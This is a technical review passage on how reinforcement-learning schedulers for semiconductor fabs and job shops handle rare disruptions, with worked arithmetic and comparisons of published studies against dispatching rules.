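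Later papers describe the problem similarly. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) warns that a naive approach will not encounter such events often enough to learn a response. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says they are unlikely to appear under random sampling but are key to learning good policies. Both papers, like Ciosek and Whiteson (2016), choose the simulated conditions deliberately.

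The policy must also try a good response while the event lasts. If it chooses the right response one time in twenty and gets one chance per event, there is a 60% probability that it never does so in ten events. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this directly with small language models in a puzzle world. When the right action was rare, each training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would succeed, and about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. The threshold changed with the training settings, so the figure of 35 is not a usable estimate for a factory. But the result suggests that a policy may learn nothing from a handful of successes. A long outage involves many decisions, which give the policy many chances to try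 a good action, although a good response may need dozens of those decisions to fit together.

Good average results can hide poor performance on rare events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a medical model trained on too few emergencies scored 0.337 overall but −0.285 on high-risk cases. When the researchers removed every high-risk example from the data, the model never chose emergency treatment. This evidence comes from medicine, but a plant that judges its scheduling policy by average tardiness could miss a similar weakness. Training error is also a poor warning. Yeganeh and colleagues compared saved versions of one policy and found that versions with errors of 1.8 and 6.4 both raised throughput by about 17% over first in, first out. An error so weakly related to average performance is unlikely to reveal a weakness in one rare situation.

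*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, for systems with a finite number of states, a form of temporal-difference learning can estimate rare-event quantities far more efficiently than averaging over complete runs. This gain in efficiency is plausible when an event builds up in stages. Breakdowns, failed repairs and missing spare parts may each be fairly common, so a program can learn what usually follows each one and combine the results, even if it has hardly ever seen all three in a row, but a power cut on a normal day has no earlier stages to learn from.

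### An objective that averages over outcomes

More samples would not necessarily produce a cautious policy. Call the policy in the last example A, and compare it with a policy B that keeps some capacity in reserve. B earns 99 on a normal day and loses 200 in the event. If the event has a probability of *p* each day, the averages are

$$\text{A: } 100(1-p) - 1000p = 100 - 1100p$$

$$\text{B: } 99(1-p) - 200p = 99 - 299p$$

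A has the higher average when 1 is greater than 801*p*, that is, when *p* is below 1/801. Above that probability, B does better.

| The event comes once in | Average under A | Average under B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 days | 97.80 | 98.40 | B |
| 801 days | 98.63 | 98.63 | equal |
| 1,000 days | 98.90 | 98.70 | A |
| 20 years | 99.85 | 98.96 | A |

Training that never includes the event compares 100 with 99 and always selects A. If the event occurs once in 500 days, choosing A is a mistake by the factory's own standard and loses an average of 0.6 a day. The sampling causes this mistake, and better data would correct it.

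If the event comes once in 20 years, A is the better choice under the objective, even with perfect data. Over those 20 years, B would give up about 7,300 on normal days to save 800 in the event. Most plants would refuse that trade. A plant that could not survive a loss of 1,000 might accept it, but that depends on how much risk its managers are willing to take, which more simulation cannot determine.

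The size of the loss can also be wrong. Tardiness measures late hours but leaves out the loss of a customer who leaves because of them. If the true loss from the event under A is 10,000, the break-even point moves to once in 9,801 days, or about 27 years, and B becomes the better choice even for the once-in-20-years event. Some of the apparent need for caution may therefore come from a reward that understates the damage.

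In practice the sampling and the objective interact. Suppose the event comes once in 1,000 days, which makes A better on average, and training covers 10,000 days. If the program weighs every day equally, it will select B whenever the run contains 13 or more events. Ten are expected, but about 21% of runs would contain at least 13 by chance, and the program would then select the policy with the lower average.

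Not all training methods aim for the best average. Evolution strategies, for example, often replace the scores of complete runs with their ranks. Suppose the event occurs once in 500 days, which gives B the better average, and each run lasts 30 days. About 94% of A's runs will contain no event, and each of those will rank above every run of B. Ranking therefore favours A, even if the event costs a million.

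*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, the rarity of significant events did not affect an evolution strategy, while gradient-based methods struggled. The task was to choose a partner for cooperation when most candidates refuse, and each episode offered at most one positive reward. The two results are compatible if the rare event usually occurs within each run, because the final score then reflects it however many uneventful steps come before. A once-in-20-years outage is absent from nearly every 30-day run, so the scores from those runs contain no information about it.

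Schedulers can instead be trained for the worst outcomes rather than the average, though Mayerhoff and Schmidt found that they mostly treat risk as a secondary term in the reward. Training for the worst outcomes can leave even fewer samples to learn from. The most extreme objective in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), a paper on financial hedging, uses only the worst 0.1% of simulated losses, or ten runs in every 10,000. Performance in that study changed little with less training data, but its simulator was able to generate extreme losses.

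### Reward that arrives too late

A policy can react to a disruption or prepare for it. Delayed reward is a particular problem for preparation. Aytug and colleagues describe human planners who commit their least flexible machines first, so that the versatile ones remain free if something goes wrong, and who move risky work away from periods of peak load. These choices make the schedule slightly worse at first and help only if a disruption occurs.

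Discounting removes most of that payoff from the calculation. The largest fab model in the Infineon team's experiments required at least 1,500 decisions a day. Suppose a policy keeps a machine free and the benefit comes a week later, after 10,500 decisions. Even with γ at 0.999, the benefit counts for less than 0.003% of its value, while the immediate penalty for leaving the machine idle counts in full. Training could therefore include a thousand such outages and still produce a policy that doesn't prepare for them.

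Raising γ helps only if training can assign credit to the right decisions. In the live-simulation phase of their training, Yeganeh and colleagues gave one reward for each six-hour segment, which typically contained thousands of actions. Their method spreads that reward over the whole group of overlapping events, and it improved throughput in the scenarios they tested. But if an outage ruins a segment, the reward does not identify the few decisions that made the damage worse. According to Aytug and colleagues, people in complex plants face the same difficulty, because a disruption may affect output so much later that the effect is very hard to trace to its cause.

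### Errors in the simulator

Sampling arithmetic assumes that the simulator can produce the event, and a reasonable-looking model may be unable to. Aytug and colleagues found that most research describes uncertainty through processing times, the average time between failures and the average time to repair. Suppose engineers set the average repair to four hours, which matches their records, and draw each repair time from an exponential distribution, a common textbook choice. The probability that a repair takes longer than a week is then

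$$e^{-168/4} = e^{-42} \approx 6 \times 10^{-19}$$

That is less than one repair in a quintillion. The average is correct and the simulator has breakdowns every day, but it will almost certainly never produce a week-long outage, even if it runs for another million days.

Power cuts are missing from training for a different reason. If a simulator has 100 machines, each down 5% of the time, and draws their failures independently, the probability that all are down at once is about 10⁻¹³⁰. A real power cut stops them all through a single cause. Adding a common cause to the simulator would be easy, but its designers have to think of it. They would also have to model the restart, which is the hard part for the policy because half-finished jobs need attention and many have already exceeded their waiting-time limits.

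A simulator can include a rare event and still misrepresent its consequences. In part of their mathematical analysis, Frank and colleagues assume that once a failure ends, the system returns to the state it was in before. This is reasonable for a network link that comes back after 12 hours, and they note that the analysis would work without the assumption. It fits a factory less well, because jobs keep arriving at a broken machine. A simulator that moved the waiting jobs elsewhere, or held back new ones more promptly than the real plant does, would train the policy to treat outages as mild.

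Mayerhoff and Schmidt conclude more broadly that strong results may reflect how well the policy fits its simulator rather than how robustly it would operate. Engineers can correct the simulator by comparing it with the plant on normal days, but they have no data to check it against for an event the plant has never recorded.

### Inputs outside the trained range

A week-long outage affects the queues a policy has to schedule for much longer than a week. If a bottleneck machine that is normally busy 95% of the time is down for seven days, 6.65 days' worth of work piles up in front of it. After the repair, it can reduce the backlog by only 5% of a day's work each day, so the queue takes 133 days to clear unless the plant adds capacity or releases fewer jobs. At 80% use, it would still take 28 days. Throughout that period, the policy is choosing jobs from queues that may never have occurred in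 training.

Neural networks perform poorly on such inputs. Engineers usually rescale each input using its average and standard deviation in the training data. If a queue averaged 20 jobs with a standard deviation of 5, a queue of 200 enters the network as 36 standard deviations above average. The network still returns a score for every job, but the scores don't show that it is extrapolating.

Small errors then become large ones. Suppose the network has learned to add 0.01 too much to one candidate's score for each extra job in the queue. With five jobs more than average, the error is 0.05, which will rarely change a decision. With 180 more than average, it is 1.8, which is enough to put the wrong job first in many queues. Training left this error in place because it did almost no harm in the range that training covered.

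Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, examine this problem in queueing networks, where a policy may have to generalise from queues of 10 jobs to queues of 10,000. They compressed the inputs, for example by taking logarithms, which turns 10 and 10,000 into roughly 2.4 and 9.2. In a difficult test with two queues and faulty connections, compression clearly improved a policy that they also rewarded for keeping the queues under control. Without that extra reward, the queues grew even with compressed inputs, so unfamiliar input values were only part of the problem.

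Yeganeh and colleagues warn that a policy that learns from past records can also overestimate the value of actions that are rare or absent in those records. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse. Suppose ten options are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the option with the highest estimate will look about 15 points better than it is. In ordinary situations, the data soon expose an exaggerated estimate. In an outage that the records barely cover, the exaggeration can survive training and determine the decision. Several methods counter this by lowering the estimates for actions with little support in the data, which keeps the policy close to what the plant did before. This is sensible on most days but helps little if the plant has never handled such an outage well.

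### Queues of the policy's own making

The policy can also reach unfamiliar states without any outside event. In the simplest network that Pavse and colleagues studied, one server chooses between two queues at each step. Serving an empty queue while jobs wait in the other wastes a step. The policy received a penalty at every step equal to the total number of waiting jobs, so one would expect it to learn quickly to avoid this.

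About 40% of the actions that standard PPO took were wasteful in this way. Chance made good and bad choices hard to tell apart, because a good choice could look bad if a new job arrived at the same moment, and a bad choice could appear harmless. As the queues grew, the network had to evaluate states increasingly unlike those it had learned from, and its estimates became less reliable, which let the queues grow further. With the extra reward for stability, the total number of waiting jobs stayed at 20 or below 95% of the time. In the distribution that Pavse and colleagues recorded after 100,000 steps, the standard policy never had so few jobs waiting. It was unstable in all six of their queueing set-ups.

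These policies started from random behaviour and learned without any queue resets, which is harsher than normal factory practice. Engineers would train a scheduler in simulation, restart failed runs and reject a version that served empty queues. The result shows how poor decisions and unfamiliar states can keep producing each other, but not that a finished scheduler would drift in this way.

An ordinary breakdown could start such a loop in a trained scheduler. Suppose a machine stops for two hours and the queue grows slightly beyond the range covered in training. The policy makes some poor choices, the queue is even longer when the machine returns, and the plant does not recover as it would have under a sensible rule. Engineers who look only for a rare cause would not find one, because the breakdown was routine and the rare part was the state that followed. The definition used by Frank and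 colleagues excludes this case because the policy's own actions help to cause it, but the factory's orders are still late.

### When a fixed rule is safer

A fixed dispatching rule has no neural network and often no training, but it can still have some of these problems. If engineers tune its weights on three quiet months, they have too few samples of rare events. If they choose the weights with the best average tardiness, they make the same choice between A and B. A breakdown can also make the better rule the worse one, as in the two-machine example. Rules also depend on correct data, so a formula based on due dates cannot work if a cyberattack has corrupted those dates.

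Aytug and colleagues criticise dispatching because it ranks the jobs that happen to be waiting without considering what caused a disruption or how far its effects will spread. They also note that it needs very little computing and that people find it intuitive and easy to explain. Because dispatching makes no plan in advance, there is no plan to repair when a machine fails.

Simple scheduling rules are less vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs. First in, first out selects the oldest job in the same way from a queue of 10 or 10,000. It uses only arrival times, so a faulty set-up time reading cannot affect it, whereas an error in any input could affect a policy that uses thousands. The rule may be a poor choice during an outage, but it still identifies the oldest job as accurately as before.

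Some simple formulas behave differently outside their normal range. The critical ratio rule divides the time left before a job is due by the work left on it, and the job with the smallest result goes first. Take two jobs that are both due in ten hours, one with an hour of work left and the other with ten. Their ratios are 10 and 1, so the longer job goes first. If both jobs are instead ten hours overdue, the ratios are −10 and −1, and the shorter job goes first. When a long outage has made every job late, the rule therefore switches from favouring long jobs to favouring short ones. This is not a bad response, because finishing short jobs first tends to reduce the total delay. More importantly, an engineer can work out the reversal by hand before an outage happens, which nobody can do with a network of many thousands of parameters.

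Some rules also have mathematical guarantees. Pavse and colleagues compared their policies with MaxWeight, a queueing rule based on the length of each queue and how fast the server can work on it. In some systems under heavy traffic, its queues are provably at most twice as long as the best possible. However, the rule needs accurate service rates, and the rates it was given may be wrong for a damaged machine. It also cannot add capacity, and in one test with a very high load, the queues grew under every method. If a week-long outage leaves a plant with more work than its machines can ever finish, changing the order of the jobs will determine which customers wait but will not stop the backlog from growing.

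*RL-QN* (2020) combines the two approaches, using a learned policy while the queues are below a threshold and a simple rule when they are above it. Because long queues are unlikely in a stable system, the rule is seldom needed, and the paper proves that average queue lengths can come arbitrarily close to the optimum as the threshold rises. The simple rule therefore covers the conditions with the least training data. But queue length is the method's only test for unfamiliar conditions, and reported queues can look normal during a sensor fault or a cyberattack.

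## What tests under disruption have found

Test results depend on which disruptions the tests include. In the two-machine example, a policy trained only on one- and two-hour repairs would learn to follow EDD, the better rule for short repairs. Engineers could test it on ten thousand more repairs of those lengths and find nothing wrong, but it would do worse than SPT in a four-hour breakdown.

### Four kinds of test

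Testers can change four things between training and testing:

- New random draws: the simulator keeps its settings but uses different random numbers, so other machines fail at other times.
- New load mixes: the plant receives different products or a different volume of work.
- Larger disruptions: the events are of a familiar kind, but they last longer or stop more machines than any in training.
- New kinds of event: the test includes something that training never did, such as a power cut or a faulty sensor.

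A good result on new random draws means that the policy has not simply overfitted to one sequence of breakdowns. It is weak evidence about rare events, because the simulator may be unable to produce them and most tests are short. A policy that completes 30 independent runs without a disaster could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, since a policy that fails in 9.5% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 30 without a failure. After 100 runs without a disaster, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3%.

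Most studies report an average, but planners who worry about a single terrible week also need to know the spread between runs and the worst result. A policy that loses little performance when conditions change can still produce worse schedules than one that loses more. In the five-machine Minifab, Stöckermann and colleagues found that a policy trained with PPO coped quite well with new breakdowns. Policies trained with evolution strategies lost some of their advantage but still produced better schedules than the PPO policy.

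A test can also mislead if it counts only finished jobs, because a policy can improve its figures by leaving the most difficult jobs until after the test ends. Tassel, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also count unfinished lots, using a forecast of how late each will be. They warn that a policy could otherwise score well while bringing the fab into a catastrophic state.

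Their study is one of four that give enough detail to classify by type of test. Two others are the fab studies, one from Infineon and one from the Politecnico di Milano with STMicroelectronics. The fourth, *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026), uses textbook job shops with frequent breakdowns.

| Study | New random draws | New load mixes | Larger disruptions | New kinds of event |
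|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stöckermann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yeganeh and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Tassel and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lassoued and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

### How much a strong baseline leaves to gain

A policy's results under disruption are easier to judge once we know how much better it is in general. Stöckermann and colleagues provide the best evidence on general performance because they ran the same training methods in the same commercial simulator on three factory models.

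| Model | Size | Baseline | Result with evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minifab | 5 machines, 6 steps | SRPT, the best of five rules | Double-digit percentage cut in tardiness, single-digit rise in throughput |
| SMT2020 | Over 1,000 machines, up to 632 steps | Critical ratio, after urgent lots and set-ups | Double-digit percentage cut in tardiness, single-digit rise in throughput |
| Infineon's own data | Over 1,000 machines, more than ten times as many products as SMT2020 | Combinations of rules that experts tuned for each equipment group | Up to 4% better tardiness, up to 1% more throughput |

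The gain is much smaller on the real data, and there are two plausible reasons. The real fab is harder to schedule because some steps can run on only a few of the machines in a group and processing time depends on the machine, whereas in SMT2020 all machines in a group are interchangeable. The baseline is also better, since engineers have already captured much of what a policy could learn. Both factors differ between the two models, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

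The 4% and 1% figures are the best results, and a typical result would be lower. However, the policy controlled only some of the machines in the Infineon model, because the team lacked the computing power to extend it to the whole fab. Gains grew with the share of machines it controlled. A 1% gain is also worth having in a plant that costs millions of dollars a week to run.

Training with PPO improved results only in the Minifab. Stöckermann and colleagues suspect that in the larger models the effects of a decision arrived too late, the measurements were too noisy, and the critic's estimates were too inaccurate. Updating the policy from complete runs made training steadier in the Minifab, but complete runs of the larger models produced too much data to fit in memory. More memory and more parallel simulations might have changed the result.

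Yeganeh and colleagues got PPO to work in a large fab model, using a method that spreads one reward over a group of overlapping events. They trained several policies in two phases. In the offline phase, the policies learned only from records of a simulated fab where lots were picked at random. In the online phase, they continued learning by making decisions in the simulator. The table gives each scheduler's throughput compared with FIFO, with the half-width of a 95% confidence interval adjusted for three performance measures.

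| Scheduler | Training | Throughput compared with FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | −21.2% ± 3.0 |
| SPT | None | +13.9% ± 4.1 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Offline | +14.7% ± 4.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Offline | +17.5% ± 6.3 |
| Double Q-learning | Offline | +18.0% ± 5.3 |
| PPO | Offline, then online | +16.3% ± 6.5 |
| Double Q-learning | Offline, then online | +19.7% ± 4.8 |
| Soft actor-critic | Offline, then online | +20.7% ± 5.1 |

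In the offline experiments, the program learned from the records of a fab that produced 21% less than FIFO would have, yet the resulting policies beat FIFO by 15% to 18%. A plant could in principle start this way without letting an untrained policy control its machines.

The baseline is much weaker than Infineon's, though. SPT, which needs no training, already achieves two thirds of the best policy's gain over FIFO, and the best policy produced about 6% more than SPT. The comparison also left out due-date rules and tuned combinations of rules, and the reward covered throughput and machine use but not lateness. Yeganeh and colleagues ran paired statistical tests to compare versions of their training methods, but not to compare the policies with SPT. The evidence that the policies beat a good simple rule is therefore weaker than one would think from the headline figure of 20.7%.

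The reported gain depends on the baseline, even within one model. Tassel and colleagues trained policies on two versions of SMT2020 and describe their scheduler as the first learned one for a modern fab model of this complexity. They score schedules by combining lateness, a fixed penalty for each late lot, and the lot's priority, so lower is better. In the version with two high-volume products, they report a score 16.68% lower than that of the best dispatching rule. That figure compares the policy's 33,171 with 39,813 for critical ratio, but FIFO did better than critical ratio, at 38,014, and the gain over FIFO is 12.7%. In the version with ten products, the policy's score is 7.66% lower than FIFO's.

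In the two-product version, the policy delivered about 45% of regular lots on time, while neither rule delivered any. The rules' result suggests that nobody had tuned the baseline for this plant. A real fab that missed every regular due date for six months would have changed its rules, its due dates or the amount of work it accepted. The later Infineon figures are a better guide to what a policy adds to a factory whose engineers have already made such changes.

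### New breakdowns of a familiar kind

Lassoued and colleagues modelled a shop where breakdowns were routine, setting the failure rate so that a machine was likely to fail during an operation. When one did, the operation paused and resumed after the repair. In their example, one job needed 14 time steps on a machine but took 18 because the machine was down for four. An action mask prevented the policy from starting work on a broken machine.

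Every method ran 100 times on each shop with the same list of random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulator's random draws, so the policy and the rules faced the same breakdowns. The goal was a short makespan, the time from the start until the last job is finished. In 20 small shops, with up to ten jobs and five machines, the policy's average makespan was 3% shorter than the average of twelve dispatching rules.

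An average of twelve rules is a lenient baseline because it includes bad rules, and no plant would choose among them at random. Across the small shops, the best single rule, which favours jobs with many steps, had an average makespan of 86.7. The policy's was 84.8, or 2.2% shorter. Lassoued and colleagues also compared the policy with the best rule for each shop, a strict comparison because nobody would know that rule in advance. The policy was better in seven shops, equal in twelve and worse in one, though in three of the seven the difference was 0.2 time steps or less, well within the margin of error. This is a respectable result for a single method under constant machine failures.

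The larger shops are less favourable.

| Jobs × machines | Policy | Average of twelve rules | SPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 1,545 | 1,580 | 1,562 |
| 20 × 20 | 2,114 | 2,140 | 2,214 |
| 50 × 15 | 3,627 | 3,659 | 3,575 |
| 100 × 20 | 6,297 | 6,321 | 6,268 |
| Average of all eight sizes | 3,002 | 3,031 | 3,027 |

SPT finished 1.4% sooner than the policy with 50 jobs on 15 machines and 0.5% sooner with 100 jobs on 20 machines. But with 20 jobs on 20 machines, SPT was one of the worst rules and the policy did best. The policy's main advantage seems to be consistency, which would help a plant that cannot predict which rule will suit next month's work. The benefit would be smaller for a plant that tests its rules regularly.

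In Lassoued and colleagues' results, the policy's gain over the average rule falls from 2.2% in the smallest of these shops to 0.4% in the largest, although they conclude that the improvement was particularly notable in the larger shops. When they added jobs that arrive at random times in three small shops, the policy beat the rules by about 2% on average and by up to 8%.

The comparison has no matching runs without breakdowns, so these results do not show how much the breakdowns worsened each method's performance. The policy could be better at handling failures, or it could be a slightly better scheduler in general that loses as much performance to failures as any rule. Overall performance matters more to a plant than the reason for it, but the reason affects what to expect from a longer outage. If the policy is only better at ordinary sequencing, there is no particular reason to expect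 its advantage to grow when machines are down for longer.

SMT2020 also includes breakdowns and planned maintenance. Tassel and colleagues trained on six-month runs partly because breakdowns are relatively rare in the model, and shorter runs would have contained too few. They tested each policy with 100 random seeds, or 50 simulated years in all. An event that happens once in 20 years would occur two or three times in a test of that length, if the simulator could generate it.

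The reported figures also limit how bad the policy's worst run can have been. In the two-product version, its cost averaged 33,171, with a standard deviation of 1,656. None of 100 values can lie more than 9.9 standard deviations from their average, so no run cost more than about 50% above it. The policy therefore had no catastrophe in 50 years of ordinary breakdowns. Its costs varied more than those of the rules, with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, compared with 3.5% for FIFO and 2.3% for critical ratio. Even so, a run would have to be nearly three standard deviations worse than the policy's average to cost as much as a typical run under FIFO.

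An average over all products can hide poor results for one of them. In the ten-product version, the policy delivered 24% of the regular lots of product 5 on time, while critical ratio delivered none. Yet these lots took an average of 41.6 days under the policy and 31.3 under critical ratio. The fixed penalty for each late lot probably explains this, because it gives the policy more reason to finish a lot that can still be on time than to speed up one that is already late. Tassel and colleagues chose a high penalty for that reason. After a long outage, when many lots are already late, such a policy could leave some customers waiting for a very long time.

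How well a policy handles new breakdowns also depends on which machines it controls. In the Minifab, Stöckermann and colleagues trained policies with evolution strategies on one fixed sequence of breakdowns (a single random seed). On new sequences, a policy that controlled every machine kept part of its gain, but one that controlled only the photolithography machine did not generalise well. The pattern was the same in SMT2020. A policy that controls only one type of machine has few ways to respond when a failure elsewhere changes the flow of work, which may explain the result, but the experiment does not confirm this.

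With evolution strategies, training on more sequences narrowed the gap between training and test results, but mainly because the training results became much worse. Stöckermann and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness made it hard to distinguish good versions of the policy from lucky ones. PPO, by contrast, needed many sequences and did much worse with only one.

### New loads and longer runs

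Load mixes change in every fab, and planners can estimate them only for the near future. Stöckermann and colleagues trained a policy to control photolithography and wet processing in the Infineon model, using two load scenarios with two random seeds for each. They then tested it on several scenarios, including some it had not trained on, and it kept part of its advantage over the tuned rules. But tardiness was slightly worse than under those rules in at least one scenario, as was throughput in at least one. Training also improved results more in one of its two scenarios than in the other.

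This result is the most relevant of these for a plant with good rules. A change in the product mix is an ordinary event, much milder than a week-long outage, yet in some cases it turned a small gain into a loss, though the loss was also small. Stöckermann and colleagues expect that training on more scenarios in parallel would help, although more variety had hurt training in the Minifab. They also mention retraining the policy in each planning cycle. This would suit a change that planners can foresee, but the new policy would probably be less robust to anything else.

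A long run can test a policy, because queues build up and loads drift over time. In SMT2020, a policy trained on 50 days still beat the critical ratio rule on both measures over six months, though by a somewhat smaller margin. Training on the full six months might restore the larger margin, but each training run would take about four times as long.

Tassel and colleagues ran their policies for a year, twice as long as the training runs. They describe the results as similar, which is true of the comparison with critical ratio, but most of the advantage over FIFO disappeared in the two-product version.

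| | Cost over six months | Cost over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 33,171 | 39,775 |
| FIFO | 38,014 | 41,080 |
| Critical ratio | 39,813 | 46,403 |
| Policy's gain over FIFO | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Policy's gain over critical ratio | 16.7% | 14.3% |

The time that lots spent in the fab also rose. For the slower of the two products, the average regular lot took 64 days in the six-month test and 80 days in the one-year test, an increase of 25%. Under FIFO, the average rose from 94 to 98 days. Some of this difference may arise because the average counts only finished lots. A lot that takes seven months cannot finish in a six-month test, so a policy that finishes many lots quickly but leaves others behind would look best in a short test. However, the gap with FIFO also narrowed on cost, which includes unfinished lots.

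In the ten-product version, the result for one product reversed in the longer test. Regular lots of product 4 took 41 days under the policy and 45 under critical ratio in the six-month test, but 62 days under the policy and 49 under critical ratio over a year. None of these runs included an unusual event. If a policy can perform this much worse merely because the test runs longer than its training runs did, a short test after an outage could also miss most of the damage, especially when the queues take months to clear.

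Yeganeh and colleagues tested their policies on ten scenarios held out from a set of 31, all from the same fab. The scenarios differed in work in progress and operating configuration. Each test ran for 90 shifts from each of three random starting points. The best policy's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points in its gain over FIFO across the ten scenarios. With ten values, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average, so this policy must have gained at least about 5% over FIFO in every scenario. By the same calculation, PPO could have done slightly worse than FIFO in one scenario.

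All 31 scenarios came from about one month of production. Yeganeh and colleagues split them to keep training and test scenarios as far apart in time as possible, but the test scenarios are numbered 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30. If the numbers follow the calendar, each test scenario is about a day away from the training scenarios before and after it. A fab changes little in a day, so the test covers new states of the plant but not new seasons, products or machines. Yeganeh and colleagues recommend using more varied data from a longer period.

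The starting conditions came closer to a test of recovery. Before each evaluation, the simulated fab ran for 20 shifts with lots picked at random, so every policy started with the queues left by poor dispatching. All the policies handled these queues, but the offline training data also came from a randomly run fab and so contained similar ones.

### Shifting the plan or solving again

Instead of using a fixed rule or a learned scheduler, a factory that works from a timetable can keep the jobs in the same order and move everything later, which researchers call right-shift rescheduling. It can also run a solver again with the new facts. In the two-machine example, the EDD timetable starts with job A, and the four-hour breakdown comes before any job has started.

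| Response to the breakdown | Order of jobs | Total tardiness |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the old plan by four hours | A, B, C | 12 hours |
| Switch to SPT | B, C, A | 9 hours |
| Solve the problem again | B, C, A | 9 hours |

SPT gives the best of the six possible orders. A policy that found this order would beat the shifted plan by 25% but only match a solver, and its developers could truthfully report either result. Right-shifting is the weakest of the three baselines because it keeps the original order even if the breakdown has changed which job should go first, but it is also what happens in a plant where nobody has time to replan.

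None of the four studies makes either comparison. This is reasonable for large fabs, which dispatch without a timetable and where a solver would be too slow. Lassoued and colleagues similarly leave out solvers and search methods because they consider them impractical when the schedule must change in real time. That reason is convincing for 100 jobs on 20 machines but much less so for their small shops, since a modern solver usually needs less than a second for a job shop with five jobs and four machines. They could have used those small shops to measure how far the policy was from the best possible response to each breakdown.

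In the foil-extrusion tests by Samsonov and colleagues, which did not involve a breakdown, the solvers found better plans than the agent but took almost an hour, compared with about two minutes for the agent. If a machine fails for an hour, the repair would be nearly over by the time the solvers finished. The wait hardly matters when a machine is down for a week, and the better plan could save far more than is lost by waiting. So in small and medium-sized plants, the case for a fast policy is strongest for short, frequent disruptions, and solving again becomes more attractive as outages get longer and rarer.

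### Longer outages and new kinds of event

All four studies used the same breakdown settings in testing as in training. Testing a larger disruption would be easy and require no retraining. Engineers could run the trained policy with one bottleneck machine out of service for a day, then for a week, and compare its tardiness over the following months with that of the tuned rules. Each test run takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training.

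Very long repairs need to be tested directly, because they would rarely appear even with more random seeds. Lassoued and colleagues draw repair times from a normal distribution (a bell curve), which produces very long repairs even less often than the exponential distribution does. If repairs took four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, only about one in 32,000 would last more than eight hours.

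The action mask guarantees that the chosen action is feasible, as long as the system knows which machines have failed, but it doesn't guarantee that the action is a good one. Lassoued and colleagues describe their method as fault-tolerant because the policy always chooses the next best feasible action, however many machines are down. That ranking depends on the policy's scores, which were learned from short breakdowns. In the two-machine example, starting with job A after a four-hour breakdown is feasible but a poor choice.

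A scheduling policy can also affect how much harm an outage does, because it influences where lots are when the outage begins. Under the best policy in the tests by Yeganeh and colleagues, one segment of the process flow had a 91% higher share of lots than under FIFO, and another had a 21% lower share. Throughput in normal operation was also higher. But if a machine serving the fuller segment failed for a week, many more lots would be waiting for it than under FIFO, and some could exceed their waiting-time limits. A failure elsewhere might do less harm than under FIFO. The published results do not show which effect would be larger.

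Direct tests on new kinds of event seem even rarer, and none of the four studies includes one. This is unsurprising, because a test in the simulator used for training leaves out the same events. Some of these tests would take little work. For example, engineers could imitate a frozen production database by giving both the policy and the tuned rules data that is three hours old while the simulated factory keeps running. Testing a site-wide power cut would take more work, because someone would first have to model the restart.

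## Training a policy for disruptions

Engineers who expect a policy to handle long outages badly can change how they train it. They can vary the simulator's settings or make rare events more frequent, which gives the policy more examples to learn from. They can also score the policy on its worst results, which changes which behaviour training rewards. If conditions have already changed, they can retrain it.

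### Varying the simulator at random

Training usually keeps the simulator's settings fixed and changes only the random draws, so machines fail at different times but at the same average rate. Domain randomisation changes the settings too. Engineers choose which settings vary, such as repair times or the product mix, and give each a range. At the start of each run, the program draws a value from each range, then simulates the factory and updates the policy as usual. To earn a high average reward, the policy has to cope with many versions of the factory. According to *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the aim is to make real conditions less likely to fall outside the range covered in training.

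Varying the average repair time between training runs could correct a simulator that almost never produces a week-long outage because its repair times follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Suppose the simulator picks the average for each run from 4, 12, 24 and 48 hours, with equal probability. If every run has the same number of repairs, about one repair in 130 will take longer than a week. But the overall average also rises to 22 hours, so the policy trains for a factory where repairs take much longer than in the real one.

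Software for this kind of training already exists. Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann (2025), in *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints*, present JobShopLab, an open-source simulator with limited storage between machines, variable processing times and machine breakdowns whose probability users can set. The published experiments cover only the classical job shop and a version with storage and transport limits. The policy beat two dispatching rules in both, but neither included machine breakdowns. Tao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Dynamic Scheduling of Multi-line Polyolefin Production*, also built shutdowns into their simulator of a plastics plant, but the adaptability they report is to changing prices.

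Hoss and colleagues also cite a textbook's advice that the more random a system is, the simpler its scheduling rules should be. They think this advice exposes the limits of models without randomness, and take it as a reason to try reinforcement learning. It could equally be a reason to keep a simple dispatching rule, and only tests that include breakdowns can show which approach is right for a given plant.

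Robotics provides a clearer measurement of the benefits and drawbacks of randomisation. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone had to balance a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physical properties, while the other trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed by up to 10% every ten episodes. In 1,000 test episodes with varied properties, the fixed policy earned an average reward of 440 and the randomised one 643. During training, the randomised policy had earned 7% less than the fixed one.

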